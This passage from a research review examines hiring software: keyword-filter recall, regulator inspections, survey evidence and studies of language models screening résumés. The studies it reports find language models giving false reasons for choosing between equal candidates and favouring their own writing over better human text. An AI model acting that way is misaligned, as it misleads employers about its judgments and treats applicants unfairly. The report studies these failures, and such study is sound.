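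LinkedIn had reported much better results from its own tests. In 2019 it described a method for reordering results so that each gender's share stays close to its share of all the candidates found. The most under-represented group in a search had on average about 77% of its expected share of the first 100 results before the change, and about 99% afterwards. The method rounds to whole people. If women are 30% of the candidates found, it may leave them out of the first three places but must include at least seven in the first 25. Rounding can therefore explain a gap at the top of a list, but not a shortfall of a whole person or more in the first 25. LinkedIn may have changed the method since 2019, or the method may work differently in the version the researchers used.

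The comparison is also weaker than the one in the résumé search study, because Behzad and colleagues compared all women with all men rather than people with similar qualifications. LinkedIn's ranking has combined estimates of whether a candidate is qualified and whether they would reply to a recruiter. If men in some fields are more likely to reply, they could rank higher without being better qualified. That could make commercial sense for LinkedIn while still placing qualified women lower in the list.

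The researchers repeated many of the searches on five consecutive days and found that some groups' positions fluctuated more than others'. This can put those groups at a disadvantage, because a candidate who drops out of the top results overnight has less time to be noticed by a recruiter. Some movement is reasonable in a live database, where people change jobs and edit their profiles.

### A deaf applicant's complaint

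Few of these tests included disabled applicants. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC against HireVue and Intuit, a financial software company. The ACLU alleges that Intuit refused a deaf employee's request for human captioning in a HireVue video interview for a promotion, then rejected her and advised her to practise "active listening". It also argues that automated speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers.

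Both companies denied the allegations. HireVue said that Intuit had not used its AI-based assessment in the interview, so the parties disagree about whether any software scored the applicant. The complaint does not show how often HireVue's products misjudge deaf applicants, and the audits New York requires do not cover disability.

### Inspections by the UK regulator

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had better access than most outside testers. Between August 2023 and May 2024 it inspected companies that developed or provided AI recruitment tools, with their consent. Its staff read design documents and policies and interviewed employees, but they did not run applicants through the products. The ICO's report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), does not name the companies. The inspections did not cover generative AI or the detection of emotions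 in video interviews.

Most providers tested their tools for accuracy before selling them, and most repeated the tests afterwards. They used measures such as precision and recall, but each company set its own minimum standard. Some accepted data that correlated only slightly with the expected results. One provider did no planned accuracy test before launch and relied on its tool being "at least better than random".

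The ICO was fairly lenient about that case because the tool gave only indicative grades that recruiters could correct. It said the same standard would usually be unlawful for software that made decisions without human involvement. The report includes no recall figures. It also does not specify whether the expected results came from job performance or from recruiters' earlier judgments, so a high score might only mean that a tool's results matched those judgments.

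Many providers used the four-fifths rule to check for bias, but several had guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. The ICO found that these guesses were not accurate enough to check for bias and that applicants often did not know about them. Wrong guesses can make a biased tool look fair. For example, if equal numbers of men and women apply and a tool advances 50% of the men and 30% of the women, its impact ratio is 0.60. If the provider mislabels 30% of each sex, the apparent rates become 44% and 36%, and the ratio rises to 0.82, above the rule's threshold of 0.80.

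Outside researchers also have difficulty determining people's race. In the LinkedIn study, automated race labels matched those of human annotators only 72% of the time, even after the researchers reduced the categories to White and other.

Some tools let recruiters filter candidates by protected characteristics. One company had gathered a large database of profiles from networking sites and data vendors, and it inferred people's gender and ethnicity. Recruiters could use this information to include or exclude groups from their search results, so unequal treatment did not depend on subtle patterns in training data. The company had not itself tested the search tool for bias, and the outside firm it hired had used only artificial data.

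The UK Information Commissioner's Office made 296 recommendations to providers of hiring tools, which accepted 97% of them in full and 3% in part. The recommendations included collecting demographic information directly from candidates, testing regularly for accuracy and bias, and telling candidates how the software used their information. The providers' agreement to act does not establish that their tools became more accurate or less biased.

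The regulator's accounts of the follow-up also differ slightly. In its announcement, the ICO (2024) said it had confirmed that the companies had implemented its recommendations. In the longer report, it said only that it had followed up with certain companies where significant risks remained, and confirmed that they had done work "towards implementing" the recommendations. Neither document includes new test results.

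For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the ICO then spoke with more than 30 volunteer employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were probably letting software make decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that some may have believed they were using it only for support. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, many had not fully assessed whether their processes were fair or produced biased outcomes, although a few regularly reviewed their results. Employers said the tools had reduced hiring time and improved retention, but the ICO did not examine outcomes for applicants. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that 16 companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations by the end of March 2026.

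## Keyword filters and the qualified applicants they miss

None of these outside tests measured recall, the share of qualified applicants whom a tool advances. Keyword filters are simple enough that researchers can calculate how wording should affect recall, given a few assumptions. Simulations and employer surveys provide some further evidence.

### How a cut-off magnifies differences in wording

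A recruiter sets up a whole-word filter by listing the terms a job requires. The software searches each résumé for every term as a complete word or phrase. This prevents "Java" from matching "JavaScript", but it also prevents "budgeting" from matching "budgets". The software counts the terms it finds and advances the applicant if the count reaches a cut-off. The filter counts every listed term equally and ignores all other words, whereas Amazon's models learned a weight for each word from past résumés.

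Suppose a job lists ten terms and the filter requires seven. Enhancv's *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?*, based on interviews with recruiters, gives a very similar rule as an example: reject anyone with fewer than seven of ten required technical skills. Now take applicants who have all ten skills. Each uses the listed form of any given term with probability *p*, independently of the other terms, and otherwise uses a synonym or abbreviation that the filter misses. The filter's recall is the probability of at least seven matches:

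recall = Σ C(10, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7, 8, 9 and 10

C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the ten terms match. At p = 0.7, the probabilities of exactly seven, eight, nine and ten matches are 0.267, 0.233, 0.121 and 0.028, which add up to 0.65.

| Probability of using the listed form (*p*) | Average number of matches | Recall if seven matches are needed | Recall if four are needed |
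|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Everyone in the table is fully qualified. Recall falls steeply as p falls because the filter rejects anyone below the cut-off, however close they are. The average applicant has two matches to spare at p = 0.9, so a synonym the filter misses rarely matters, but is two matches short at p = 0.5. A longer list makes the fall steeper because the share of terms matched varies less between applicants. With 20 terms and 14 required, recall is still 0.61 at p = 0.7 but only 0.06 at p = 0.5.

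Lowering the cut-off to four lets most of these applicants through, but also more unqualified ones. Someone who has only five of the ten skills and uses the listed form 70% of the time can never pass a cut-off of seven, but has a 53% chance of passing a cut-off of four. The lower cut-off therefore increases recall but reduces precision, the share of advanced applicants who are qualified.

By the same arithmetic, the filter can have a disparate impact on equally qualified groups. If p is 0.7 in one group and 0.5 in the other, and everyone in both groups has all ten skills, the filter advances 65% of the first group and 17% of the second. The impact ratio is 0.17 / 0.65 = 0.26, far below four-fifths. An audit of selection rates would reveal this disparity, but New York's law probably does not cover a filter this simple.

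These figures come from a model and depend heavily on its assumption that terms are independent. In reality, someone who writes "RN" may also abbreviate everything else. In the extreme case, each applicant uses either all of the listed forms or none. Recall then equals *p* whatever the cut-off, and the impact ratio is 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71. Real applicants probably fall between independence and this extreme. Synonym lists raise *p*, as do applicants who copy terms from the advertisement.

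There is good evidence that men and women differ in wording. The résumé studies by Parasurama and Sedoc and by Minot and colleagues found differences even between men and women in the same field. However, some of those differences reflect different work, and neither study counted how often each group used the exact terms in a job advertisement. The studies therefore don't provide values of *p*, and a gap as large as 0.7 versus 0.5 is an assumption.

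### A simulation of keyword and embedding tools

Fofanah (2026), in *The Algorithmic Barrier*, simulated the problem with 1,000 synthetic pairs of résumés and jobs. Each job required a set of skills drawn from a vocabulary of 35. A candidate with at least 80% of the required skills counted as qualified, and 500 of the pairs met this threshold. The program then wrote the text, choosing a synonym, abbreviation or variant title for each skill at random, so wording could not affect who was qualified.

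The keyword filter advanced a candidate if it found at least 40% of the required terms as whole words. The alternative, an embedding tool, used the open model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to turn each résumé and job description into a vector of 384 numbers. The tool advanced a candidate if the cosine similarity between the two vectors was above 0.49.

Fofanah summarised performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

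F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. The keyword filter had an F1 of 0.92 when candidates mostly used standard terms, but only 0.28 when wording varied a lot. If precision stayed near 0.90 with varied wording, recall would have been about 17%. The embedding tool's F1 fell only from 0.73 to 0.69, so it was worse than the keyword filter on standard wording but much better on varied wording.

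Fofanah gives precision and recall separately for a variation level of 70%. The last two columns follow from those figures.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | Qualified candidates advanced | Unqualified candidates advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 261 | about 29 |
| Embedding tool | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 449 | about 287 |

The embedding tool missed 51 qualified candidates, compared with 239 for the keyword filter. But it also advanced about 736 of the 1,000 candidates, while the filter advanced about 290, so its high recall came largely from rejecting few people. Advancing everyone would have given a recall of 1, a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67. The embedding tool's F1 of 0.72 was barely better.

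A fairer comparison would hold the number of advanced candidates roughly equal. Fofanah's results for other cut-offs make this possible:

| Embedding cut-off | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.11 |

At a cut-off of 0.60, the embedding tool advanced about 327 candidates, 245 of them qualified. The keyword filter advanced fewer candidates but more qualified ones, even though 70% variation in wording should have favoured the embedding tool. In this simulation, an employer that could review only 300 applications would have done better with the keyword filter. The embedding tool did better when the employer could review many more applications, and presumably would also do better if wording varied more.

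The embedding tool's recall also falls sharply when its cut-off is raised. Moving the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.70 reduces recall from 0.87 to 0.11, or from about 435 qualified candidates to 55. The scores are bunched together, with about 61% of the qualified candidates scoring between 0.50 and 0.65. A recruiter choosing a cut-off is unlikely to know this. A rule such as "seven of ten terms" has a plain meaning, but a cosine of 0.60 means little until someone has checked which applicants fall on either side of it.

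Embeddings can find qualified people who used other words, but they lose precision because people can describe different skills in similar language. In Fofanah's example, an embedding can match "statistical modeling with Python" to "machine learning using scikit-learn", although the phrases share no keyword. This helps if the employer would accept either kind of experience, but if the job requires machine learning, a statistician who has never done any may score well too.

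For this reason Fofanah recommends using embeddings to find candidates for a person to review, not to accept or reject them automatically. The advice fits the figures, but following it requires enough resources for the reviews. An employer with one vacancy may prefer the 57 or so candidates who scored above 0.70, nearly all of them qualified, and have no reason to consider the 445 qualified candidates who scored lower.

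### Why a second paper found no loss of precision

Fofanah's next paper, *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (February 2026), reported a much better result for embeddings. The keyword filter had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.45, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for the embedding tool. On these figures, switching to embeddings would recover most of the qualified applicants the filter missed, and a smaller share of the applicants who passed would be unqualified.

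A tool that ranks people more accurately can improve both recall and precision, although moving the cut-off on a single tool trades one against the other. The two papers' results therefore differ on how well embeddings rank candidates. They also differ on the precision of keyword filters, which is 0.90 in one paper and 0.62 in the other.

The February results are not an independent check on the January ones, because an earlier version of the January paper contained the same precision, recall and F1 figures as the February paper. The latest version replaced them with the ones described above, and its text now reports a real loss of precision. A cut-off of 0.70 gave a recall of 0.94 in the earlier version but gives 0.11 in the latest.

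The latest January version deserves more weight because it specifies the embedding model, the keyword rule, the cut-offs and the definition of a qualified candidate, and its counts agree with its rates. The February paper does not name its embedding model or give its keyword cut-off. Its reported figures also imply that the two tools had different acceptance rates, although Fofanah describes them as comparable. For every 100 qualified candidates, the keyword filter must have advanced 0.45 × 100 / 0.62 = 73 people, and the embedding tool 0.92 × 100 / 0.89 = 103, about 42% more. Some of the gain in recall may therefore have come from a looser cut-off.

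The February paper also treats "statistical analysis" and "data modeling" as two names for one skill. In many IT jobs, data modeling means designing how a database stores information, which a statistician may never have done. If the simulation counts such pairs as equivalent, an embedding tool that matches them is scored as correct, even though an employer might consider the match a mistake.

Neither paper tests a real product. The résumés are synthetic, the keyword filter is a simplified stand-in, and Fofanah had no access to employers' records. The January paper also proposes JobOS, the author's own system, which would use embeddings to translate applicants' résumés, so the comparison is partly an argument for that design. Fofanah states in the latest version that varied wording was built into the data, so the direction of the result was expected, and that the size of the effect is not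 evidence about the labour market.

Both papers nevertheless say that audits of hiring systems have documented a collapse in recall, without citing any such audit. The published New York audits could not have documented one because they report selection and scoring rates, and the pymetrics studies examined games, not keyword filters. The steep fall in recall follows from the arithmetic of a cut-off, but that arithmetic doesn't show how often it happens to real applicants.

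### "Hidden Workers"

The best-known evidence from employers is *Hidden Workers* (2021), by Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School and colleagues there and at the consultancy Accenture. They surveyed more than 2,250 executives and more than 8,000 workers who had trouble getting a job or more hours in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Fuller told the Harvard Gazette (*New study says hidden workers are being excluded*, 2021) that most academic research on labour markets looks at workers and neglects how employers make decisions.

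Most of the executives (88%) agreed that their hiring process screened out qualified high-skilled candidates because they did not match the exact criteria in the job description. For middle-skilled jobs, which require more than a high-school education but less than a four-year degree, the figure was 94%. These percentages don't measure how many qualified applicants were rejected, since an executive could agree whether they thought the process lost one good candidate a year or half of them. The answers were also impressions, because few employers track what happens to the people they reject.

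Employers in the study filtered on much more than keywords. About half screened out applicants with an employment gap of more than six months. Fofanah's account of the study also lists narrow credential definitions and exact keyword matches, and notes that applicants with caregiving gaps or military service fare especially badly. A nurse who took eight months off work to look after a parent would fail a six-month gap filter however she worded her résumé, so better text matching would not help her.

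Several filters in a row can reject many qualified applicants even if each seems mild. Suppose a keyword filter advances 65% of qualified applicants, and a second filter rejects the 20% of those who have a long gap in employment. Together the two filters advance 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% of qualified applicants. Adding a degree requirement that 80% of the remaining applicants meet reduces that to 42%.

The study estimated that the United States had more than 27 million hidden workers. Fofanah describes them as people screened out by automated processes, but this is an overstatement because the estimate includes part-time workers who want full-time jobs, the long-term unemployed, and people who are not looking for work but would take a job in the right circumstances. Some of them may never have been screened by software. The study supports the claim that many employers believe their criteria are too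 rigid, but it does not measure how many people software rejected.

### Does the software reject anyone automatically?

People often claim online that applicant tracking systems reject 75% of résumés before anyone reads them. Enhancv, which sells a résumé builder, found that the figure is usually repeated without a source, and interviewed 25 US recruiters in September and October 2025 to check it. Only two (8%) had a system that rejected applicants on the content of their résumés, for example because of a low match score. The other 23 said people made those rejections, except when applicants failed knockout questions about matters such as work permits and required licences.

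Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish a precise rate. Even if the recruiters had been a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 26%. The article is also inconsistent about the two cases. It first places them in the Bullhorn and BambooHR systems, then describes a recruiter who used a rejection threshold in a third system, Phenom.

Larger surveys have mostly found much higher figures. *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, from the résumé-builder company MyPerfectResume, reports a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US human resources employees. In it, 65% said AI rejected some applicants before a person saw them, and 14% said it rejected more than half. In an August 2025 survey covered by CPA Practice Advisor, 35% of companies let AI reject candidates at any stage, and another 39% allowed it only at the first résumé screening. *AI Hiring*,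 from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, cites a 2024 survey in which 71% of business leaders said their organisation let AI reject candidates without human oversight.

CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports different results from a large 2026 survey by Resume Genius. In that survey, 19% of hiring managers said AI screened out some candidates using rules set by people, and only 6% said it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review.

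Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a rejection by AI. Enhancv separated knockout questions from judgments about a résumé's content. A respondent asked only whether AI rejects applicants might include the automatic rejection of someone without a work permit. Executives may also be describing what company policy allows, while recruiters describe what they have recently seen. The sponsors' commercial interests don't settle which figures are right, since résumé companies sponsored surveys with both high and low figures.

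Recruiters may also be wrong about their own role. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers reviewed by the ICO, the UK regulator, often were. The ICO found the tension between efficiency and real human involvement most noticeable when employers rejected people. A recruiter who clicks "reject" on 400 low-scoring applications without opening them would truthfully tell an interviewer that the software rejects nobody, even though the recruiter relied only on its scores.

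However, the regulator's definition of a decision excludes rejections based on a yes-or-no "kill question", because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the applicant. Such a question can still turn away qualified people if the requirement behind it is unnecessary. One recruiter told Enhancv that her system automatically removed applicants without a bachelor's degree when the position required one. Separately, the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that a score below a set threshold may lead to rejection before a recruiter can review the application.

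### Applications that nobody opens

A low ranking can amount to a rejection if nobody opens the application, as Oregon State University's *Why You Didn't Hear Back* (2025) argues. Enhancv's interviews suggest that unopened applications are common. Recruiters described receiving 1,000 or 2,000 applications for some jobs and stopping their review once they had a strong shortlist. One said her team might start interviewing from the first 300 before looking at the rest.

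Whether software is to blame for missed qualified applicants depends on the order in which the recruiter reads applications. In Enhancv's sample, 52% of recruiters said that applying early helps because they review applications in the order they arrive. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are qualified and arrive in random order, a recruiter who reads the first 300 applications will see about 30 of the qualified applicants, so recall is 30% even without a filter. If the recruiter sorts by match score first, wording can affect which applicants are in the top 300.

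A keyword filter should therefore be compared with what the employer would otherwise do, which is often not a careful reading of every résumé. In Fofanah's simulation at 70% variation, the filter advanced about 290 candidates, including 261 of the 500 who were qualified. Picking 290 at random would have found about 145 qualified candidates. The filter missed nearly half of the qualified candidates but still did much better than random selection. It could also be less fair than random selection, which gives every qualified applicant the same chance, because it repeatedly rejects applicants who use different words.

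### The missing field data

No employer or vendor appears to have published, in 2025 or 2026, a measurement of how many qualified applicants its keyword filter rejects. The closest evidence comes from opinion surveys. In the MyPerfectResume survey, 47% of respondents said AI may have filtered out candidates they would have advanced, and in the August 2025 survey, 57% of the companies using AI worried that it could screen out qualified people. These answers don't measure a false negative rate, and respondents who have never looked at the rejected applications have little basis for them.

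Employers could roughly estimate a filter's recall without interviewing rejected applicants, by reading a random sample of their résumés, which are often still in the applicant tracking system. Suppose a filter advances 200 of 1,000 applicants, and recruiters judge 120 of the 200 to be qualified. They then read a random 100 of the 800 rejected résumés, without seeing the match scores, and judge 10 to be qualified. That implies about 80 missed applicants and a recall of 120 / (120 + 80) = 60%. With a sample of 100, the true recall could plausibly be from about 46% to 75%, but even this range is enough to show whether the filter misses a few qualified applicants or a large share of them. The recruiters could also note which of the ten résumés failed because of a synonym and which because of an employment gap or a missing credential, since better matching would fix only the first kind of failure.

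## Whether language models keep their judgment when a résumé is reworded

Large language models can recognise synonyms that a keyword filter misses, but wording can still affect their output in less predictable ways. A model might score the same career differently when it is presented as bullet points than when it is presented as prose polished by a chatbot. Since 2025, several research teams have tested this by changing a résumé's presentation and its qualifications separately and comparing the models' answers.

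### Five versions of each résumé

Chen and Xiao (2026) ran the most direct test in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They took 17 occupations from the US database O\*NET and listed the skills, knowledge and tasks each requires. For each occupation they invented six candidates (two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified), making 102 in all.

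Each candidate had a résumé in bullet points and four rewritten versions of it. One version repeated the same facts in extra summary sentences, and another turned the bullets into paragraphs. A third used smoother prose of the kind a chatbot produces. The fourth imitated the errors and jumbled order that can result when software extracts text from a file. An automatic check rejected any version that dropped a required fact, added a skill or revealed the candidate's level, and 505 of the 510 résumés passed.

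The models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores. They measured validity as the share of pairs in which the stronger candidate got the higher score. The flip rate is the share of comparisons whose outcome changed when both candidates' original résumés were replaced with versions rewritten in the same way.

| System | Validity | Flip rate | Outright reversals, at most |
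|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.781 | 29.6% | 12.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.644 | 41.4% | 18.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.611 | 31.1% | 13.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.576 | 45.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 37.7% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.551 | 28.5% | 11.9% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.488 | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| TF–IDF (word matching) | 0.476 | 5.2% | 1.1% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the best at identifying stronger candidates, but rewriting the résumés changed the results of 29.6% of its comparisons. Chen and Xiao call these changes reversals, though their formula also counts moves into or out of a tie, such as when two candidates score 80 and 78 on their original résumés and both score 79 after rewriting.

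The last column of the table separates the two kinds of change. It follows from Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that the researchers also report. If C pairs of candidates are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then without ties

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Llama-3.1-8B had an average τ of 0.755, so at most about 12% of its pairs can have swapped order. If all its flips had been swaps, τ would have been at most 1 − 2 × 0.296 = 0.41. For every language model in the table, more than half of the flips must therefore have involved a tie. A flip involving a tie is a milder instability than a swap, but it still matters to applicants because an employer has to break the tie somehow.

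### When a flip is an error

A flip can also correct a mistake. Suppose a model picks the stronger candidate in 78 of 100 pairs and rewriting flips 30 of its choices. If 15 flips turn right answers into wrong ones and 15 turn wrong answers into right ones, the model is still right 78 times. But the model was wrong only 22 times before the rewriting, so at most 22 of the flips could be corrections and at least eight would be new errors. About a fifth of the study's comparisons were between two candidates at the same level, where a flip does not make the answer right or wrong in the same way.

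A low flip rate can be equally misleading. The word-matching systems seem very stable, but they found nearly the same matches each time because the rewritten résumés kept many of the exact phrases on the occupation's list. The experiment hardly tested synonyms, which cause keyword filters to miss qualified applicants. The systems' validity was also no better than that of random scoring without ties. A program that gave everyone 50 points would have a flip rate of zero but would be useless. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) reports a similar problem in an audit of eight AI products, where several that appeared relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

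The design may understate the problem in one respect. Both candidates' résumés got the same kind of rewriting, so any bonus for a particular style cancels out. Among real applicants, who write in different styles, only some would get the bonus.

The researchers do not report how often a model's scores changed when it scored an unchanged résumé twice, so some flips may be random variation. Switching to the prompt format that Gemma's developers designed for conversations raised its validity from 0.287 to 0.576, but also raised its flip rate from 36.3% to 45.6%. For Qwen, the only model with results for each kind of rewriting, simulated extraction errors caused the most flips (47.2%) and extra summary sentences the fewest (25.2%).

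All six models are small, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and date from 2024. Anyone can download them, so a company that wants to screen résumés cheaply might plausibly run one itself. But they are far less capable than the leading models of 2026, so their flip rates should not be taken as estimates for those newer models.

### Pairs with a known better candidate

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested larger models and controlled how much better one candidate was than the other. They had language models extract the required and preferred qualifications from 186 real job advertisements. A base résumé had all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. They removed one, two or three required qualifications to make a weaker candidate, and added the same number of preferred qualifications to make a stronger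 one. The stronger candidate in each pair therefore had all of the other's qualifications and at least one more.

The models compared two résumés at a time and could decline to choose. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model picked the stronger candidate. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs, where the candidates differ only in irrelevant ways, in which the model correctly declined to choose. The table gives criterion validity first for résumés written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then for those written by Claude Sonnet 4.

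| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Share of errors in which the model declined to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.93, 0.87 | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.99, 0.99 | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 0.90, 0.83 | 0.98, 0.93 | 0.99, 0.98 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88, 0.82 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.98, 0.98 | 94% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.73, 0.66 | 0.93, 0.84 | 0.95, 0.91 | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.74 | 0.97, 0.86 | 93% |
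| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50, 0.44 | 0.77, 0.66 | 0.88, 0.76 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67, 0.64 | 0.77, 0.74 | 0.81, 0.73 | 35% |

In most of these errors, the model chose neither candidate. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the stronger candidate in 13% of the hardest pairs, but if its errors there were split between wrong choices and non-choices in the usual proportion, it picked the weaker one in only about 1%. Llama 3.1 8B, however, usually erred by picking the weaker candidate. Undecided pairs mean extra work if a recruiter reviews them, but a qualified applicant could lose out if the software breaks ties automatically.

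Some of the errors are debatable. In one pair, the résumés differed only by a sentence about the candidate's "technical curiosity and passion", and six of nine models chose neither, as many recruiters would. In another, seven of eight models did not prefer a candidate with a computer science degree over one who listed no education. But the advertisement called for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", which the other candidate may have had.

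Validity also seemed to depend on where a qualification appeared. It averaged 0.83 when the difference was in the body of the résumé and 0.66 when it was only in the opening summary. But there were only 28 summary-only cases, and nearly all concerned soft skills such as curiosity, which the models judged less well anyway.

The models did worse on résumés by real people than on generated ones. The researchers took anonymised résumés from a Reddit forum, added any missing requirements, and then made stronger and weaker versions. Criterion validity for software engineers fell by 0.09 on average. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 0.97 to 0.92, GPT-5 from 0.94 to 0.87, and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.72 to 0.43. The sample had only ten real résumés per occupation, but the drop is unsurprising because real résumés are messier.

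The wording of the employer's instructions affected some models much more than others. GPT-5 had a criterion validity of 0.94 with the original prompt and with two rewordings. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.96 with the original prompt but 0.69 when a person had reworded it. Most of that drop came from the model declining to choose more often, so a recruiter who rephrased the prompt might see many more ties.

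### Choices between equal candidates

Castleman and colleagues made equal pairs by copying a résumé, rewording the copy without changing the qualifications, and giving the two versions different signals of race or gender. For software engineers, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose in 99% of these pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. Models sometimes gave false reasons for a choice, such as better formatting when both résumés were formatted similarly.

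When the researchers did not allow ties, most models selected White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. When they allowed ties and the résumés mentioned race or gender explicitly, for instance through an award, the average model wrongly preferred a White man in 14% of equal pairs and members of the other groups in 22% to 25%. When ties were allowed but only the names differed, the rates were 10% to 12% for every group. The paper also reports that White software engineers did better than Black ones when models could decline, but this claim is unreliable because the race figures are identical to the gender figures for all nine models, probably through a copying error.

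The equal résumés differed in both wording and demographic signals, so either could explain a model's choice between them. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, kept the wording fixed. They asked five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank four copies of an application that differed only in the name or in a detail such as a hobby. The models declared a tie every time. Rewording may therefore explain some of the choices in the earlier experiment, but the two experiments also used different models and prompts.

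### Scores, verdicts and rankings

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared six kinds of answer an employer can ask a model for: a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. They used 14 jobs in India, each with a base résumé that met the requirements. For each job, they made seven weaker versions by removing one, two or three requirements and seven stronger ones by adding preferred qualifications, for a total of 210 résumés. Fifteen experts checked the jobs and the intended order of the résumés, with an average agreement of 81%.

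The researchers tested four open models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. Scores from 0 to 100 responded most reliably to changes in qualifications, and yes-or-no answers responded least. MiniMax-M3 gave a backend software engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0, which fell to 59.5 without three of the requirements and rose to 81.2 with three added preferred qualifications. But when asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted all three versions every time. The checklist was not always better, since MiniMax-M3 detected a removed requirement in only 26% of cases, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

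Scores from different models are not interchangeable. For each model, Roy and colleagues found the score cut-off that best reproduced its own yes-or-no answers. That cut-off was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two. An employer that shortlisted everyone above 70 and then switched to MiniMax-M3 could therefore start rejecting many people who would get a yes from the new model. Recall could collapse this way even if the applicants and their résumés stayed the same. Models from one developer can also disagree. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three OpenAI models gave different final judgments on 39% of résumés.

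The order of the résumés strongly affected direct comparisons. All four models Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models picked it less than half the time. The researchers infer that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, but the models could also declare a tie, so this does not necessarily follow. In rankings of four candidates, the strongest did best when listed last.

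In other studies, candidates near the top of a list have an advantage. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates with different qualifications, being listed first raised a candidate by about 0.11 of a place. Many of the models in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) also did better when the matching résumé came early. Since the favored position varies, an employer cannot correct for order with a fixed adjustment. It can run each comparison in both orders and treat conflicting answers as a tie, or have the model score each résumé separately.

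Roy and colleagues also varied applicants' names, the usual way to test language models for bias. They found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting between surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, and other surnames. But individual scores could still differ widely, as when GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened IT résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers chose such examples after seeing the results, and other examples went in the opposite direction, so these differences are better evidence of unstable scores than of bias against a caste.

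### Preference for a model's own writing

Many applicants now use a chatbot to write their résumés, and an employer may use the same model to judge them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models favour their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its contents. The researchers then showed a model its own summary and the human one for the same résumé, and asked which was stronger.

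The bias is the probability that a model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the other. A bias of 82% means the model would pick its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. Eight of the nine models favoured their own writing. After statistical adjustment for features such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the bias was between 67% and 82% for the five larger models and weaker for the small ones.

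Xu and colleagues had 18 people judge some of the pairs to check whether the models justifiably preferred their own summaries because they were clearer. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when the judges thought the human-written ones were better. The bias was generally smaller, but still present, when the models only edited an applicant's own summary.

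Much of this bias seems to be a preference for AI writing in general. Adjusted for quality, DeepSeek-V3's bias toward its own summaries was only 12% over GPT-4o's and 15.5% over Llama's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When the researchers used the human judgments instead, they found no significant self-preference between models. An applicant may therefore gain more from using any good chatbot than from guessing which one the employer uses.

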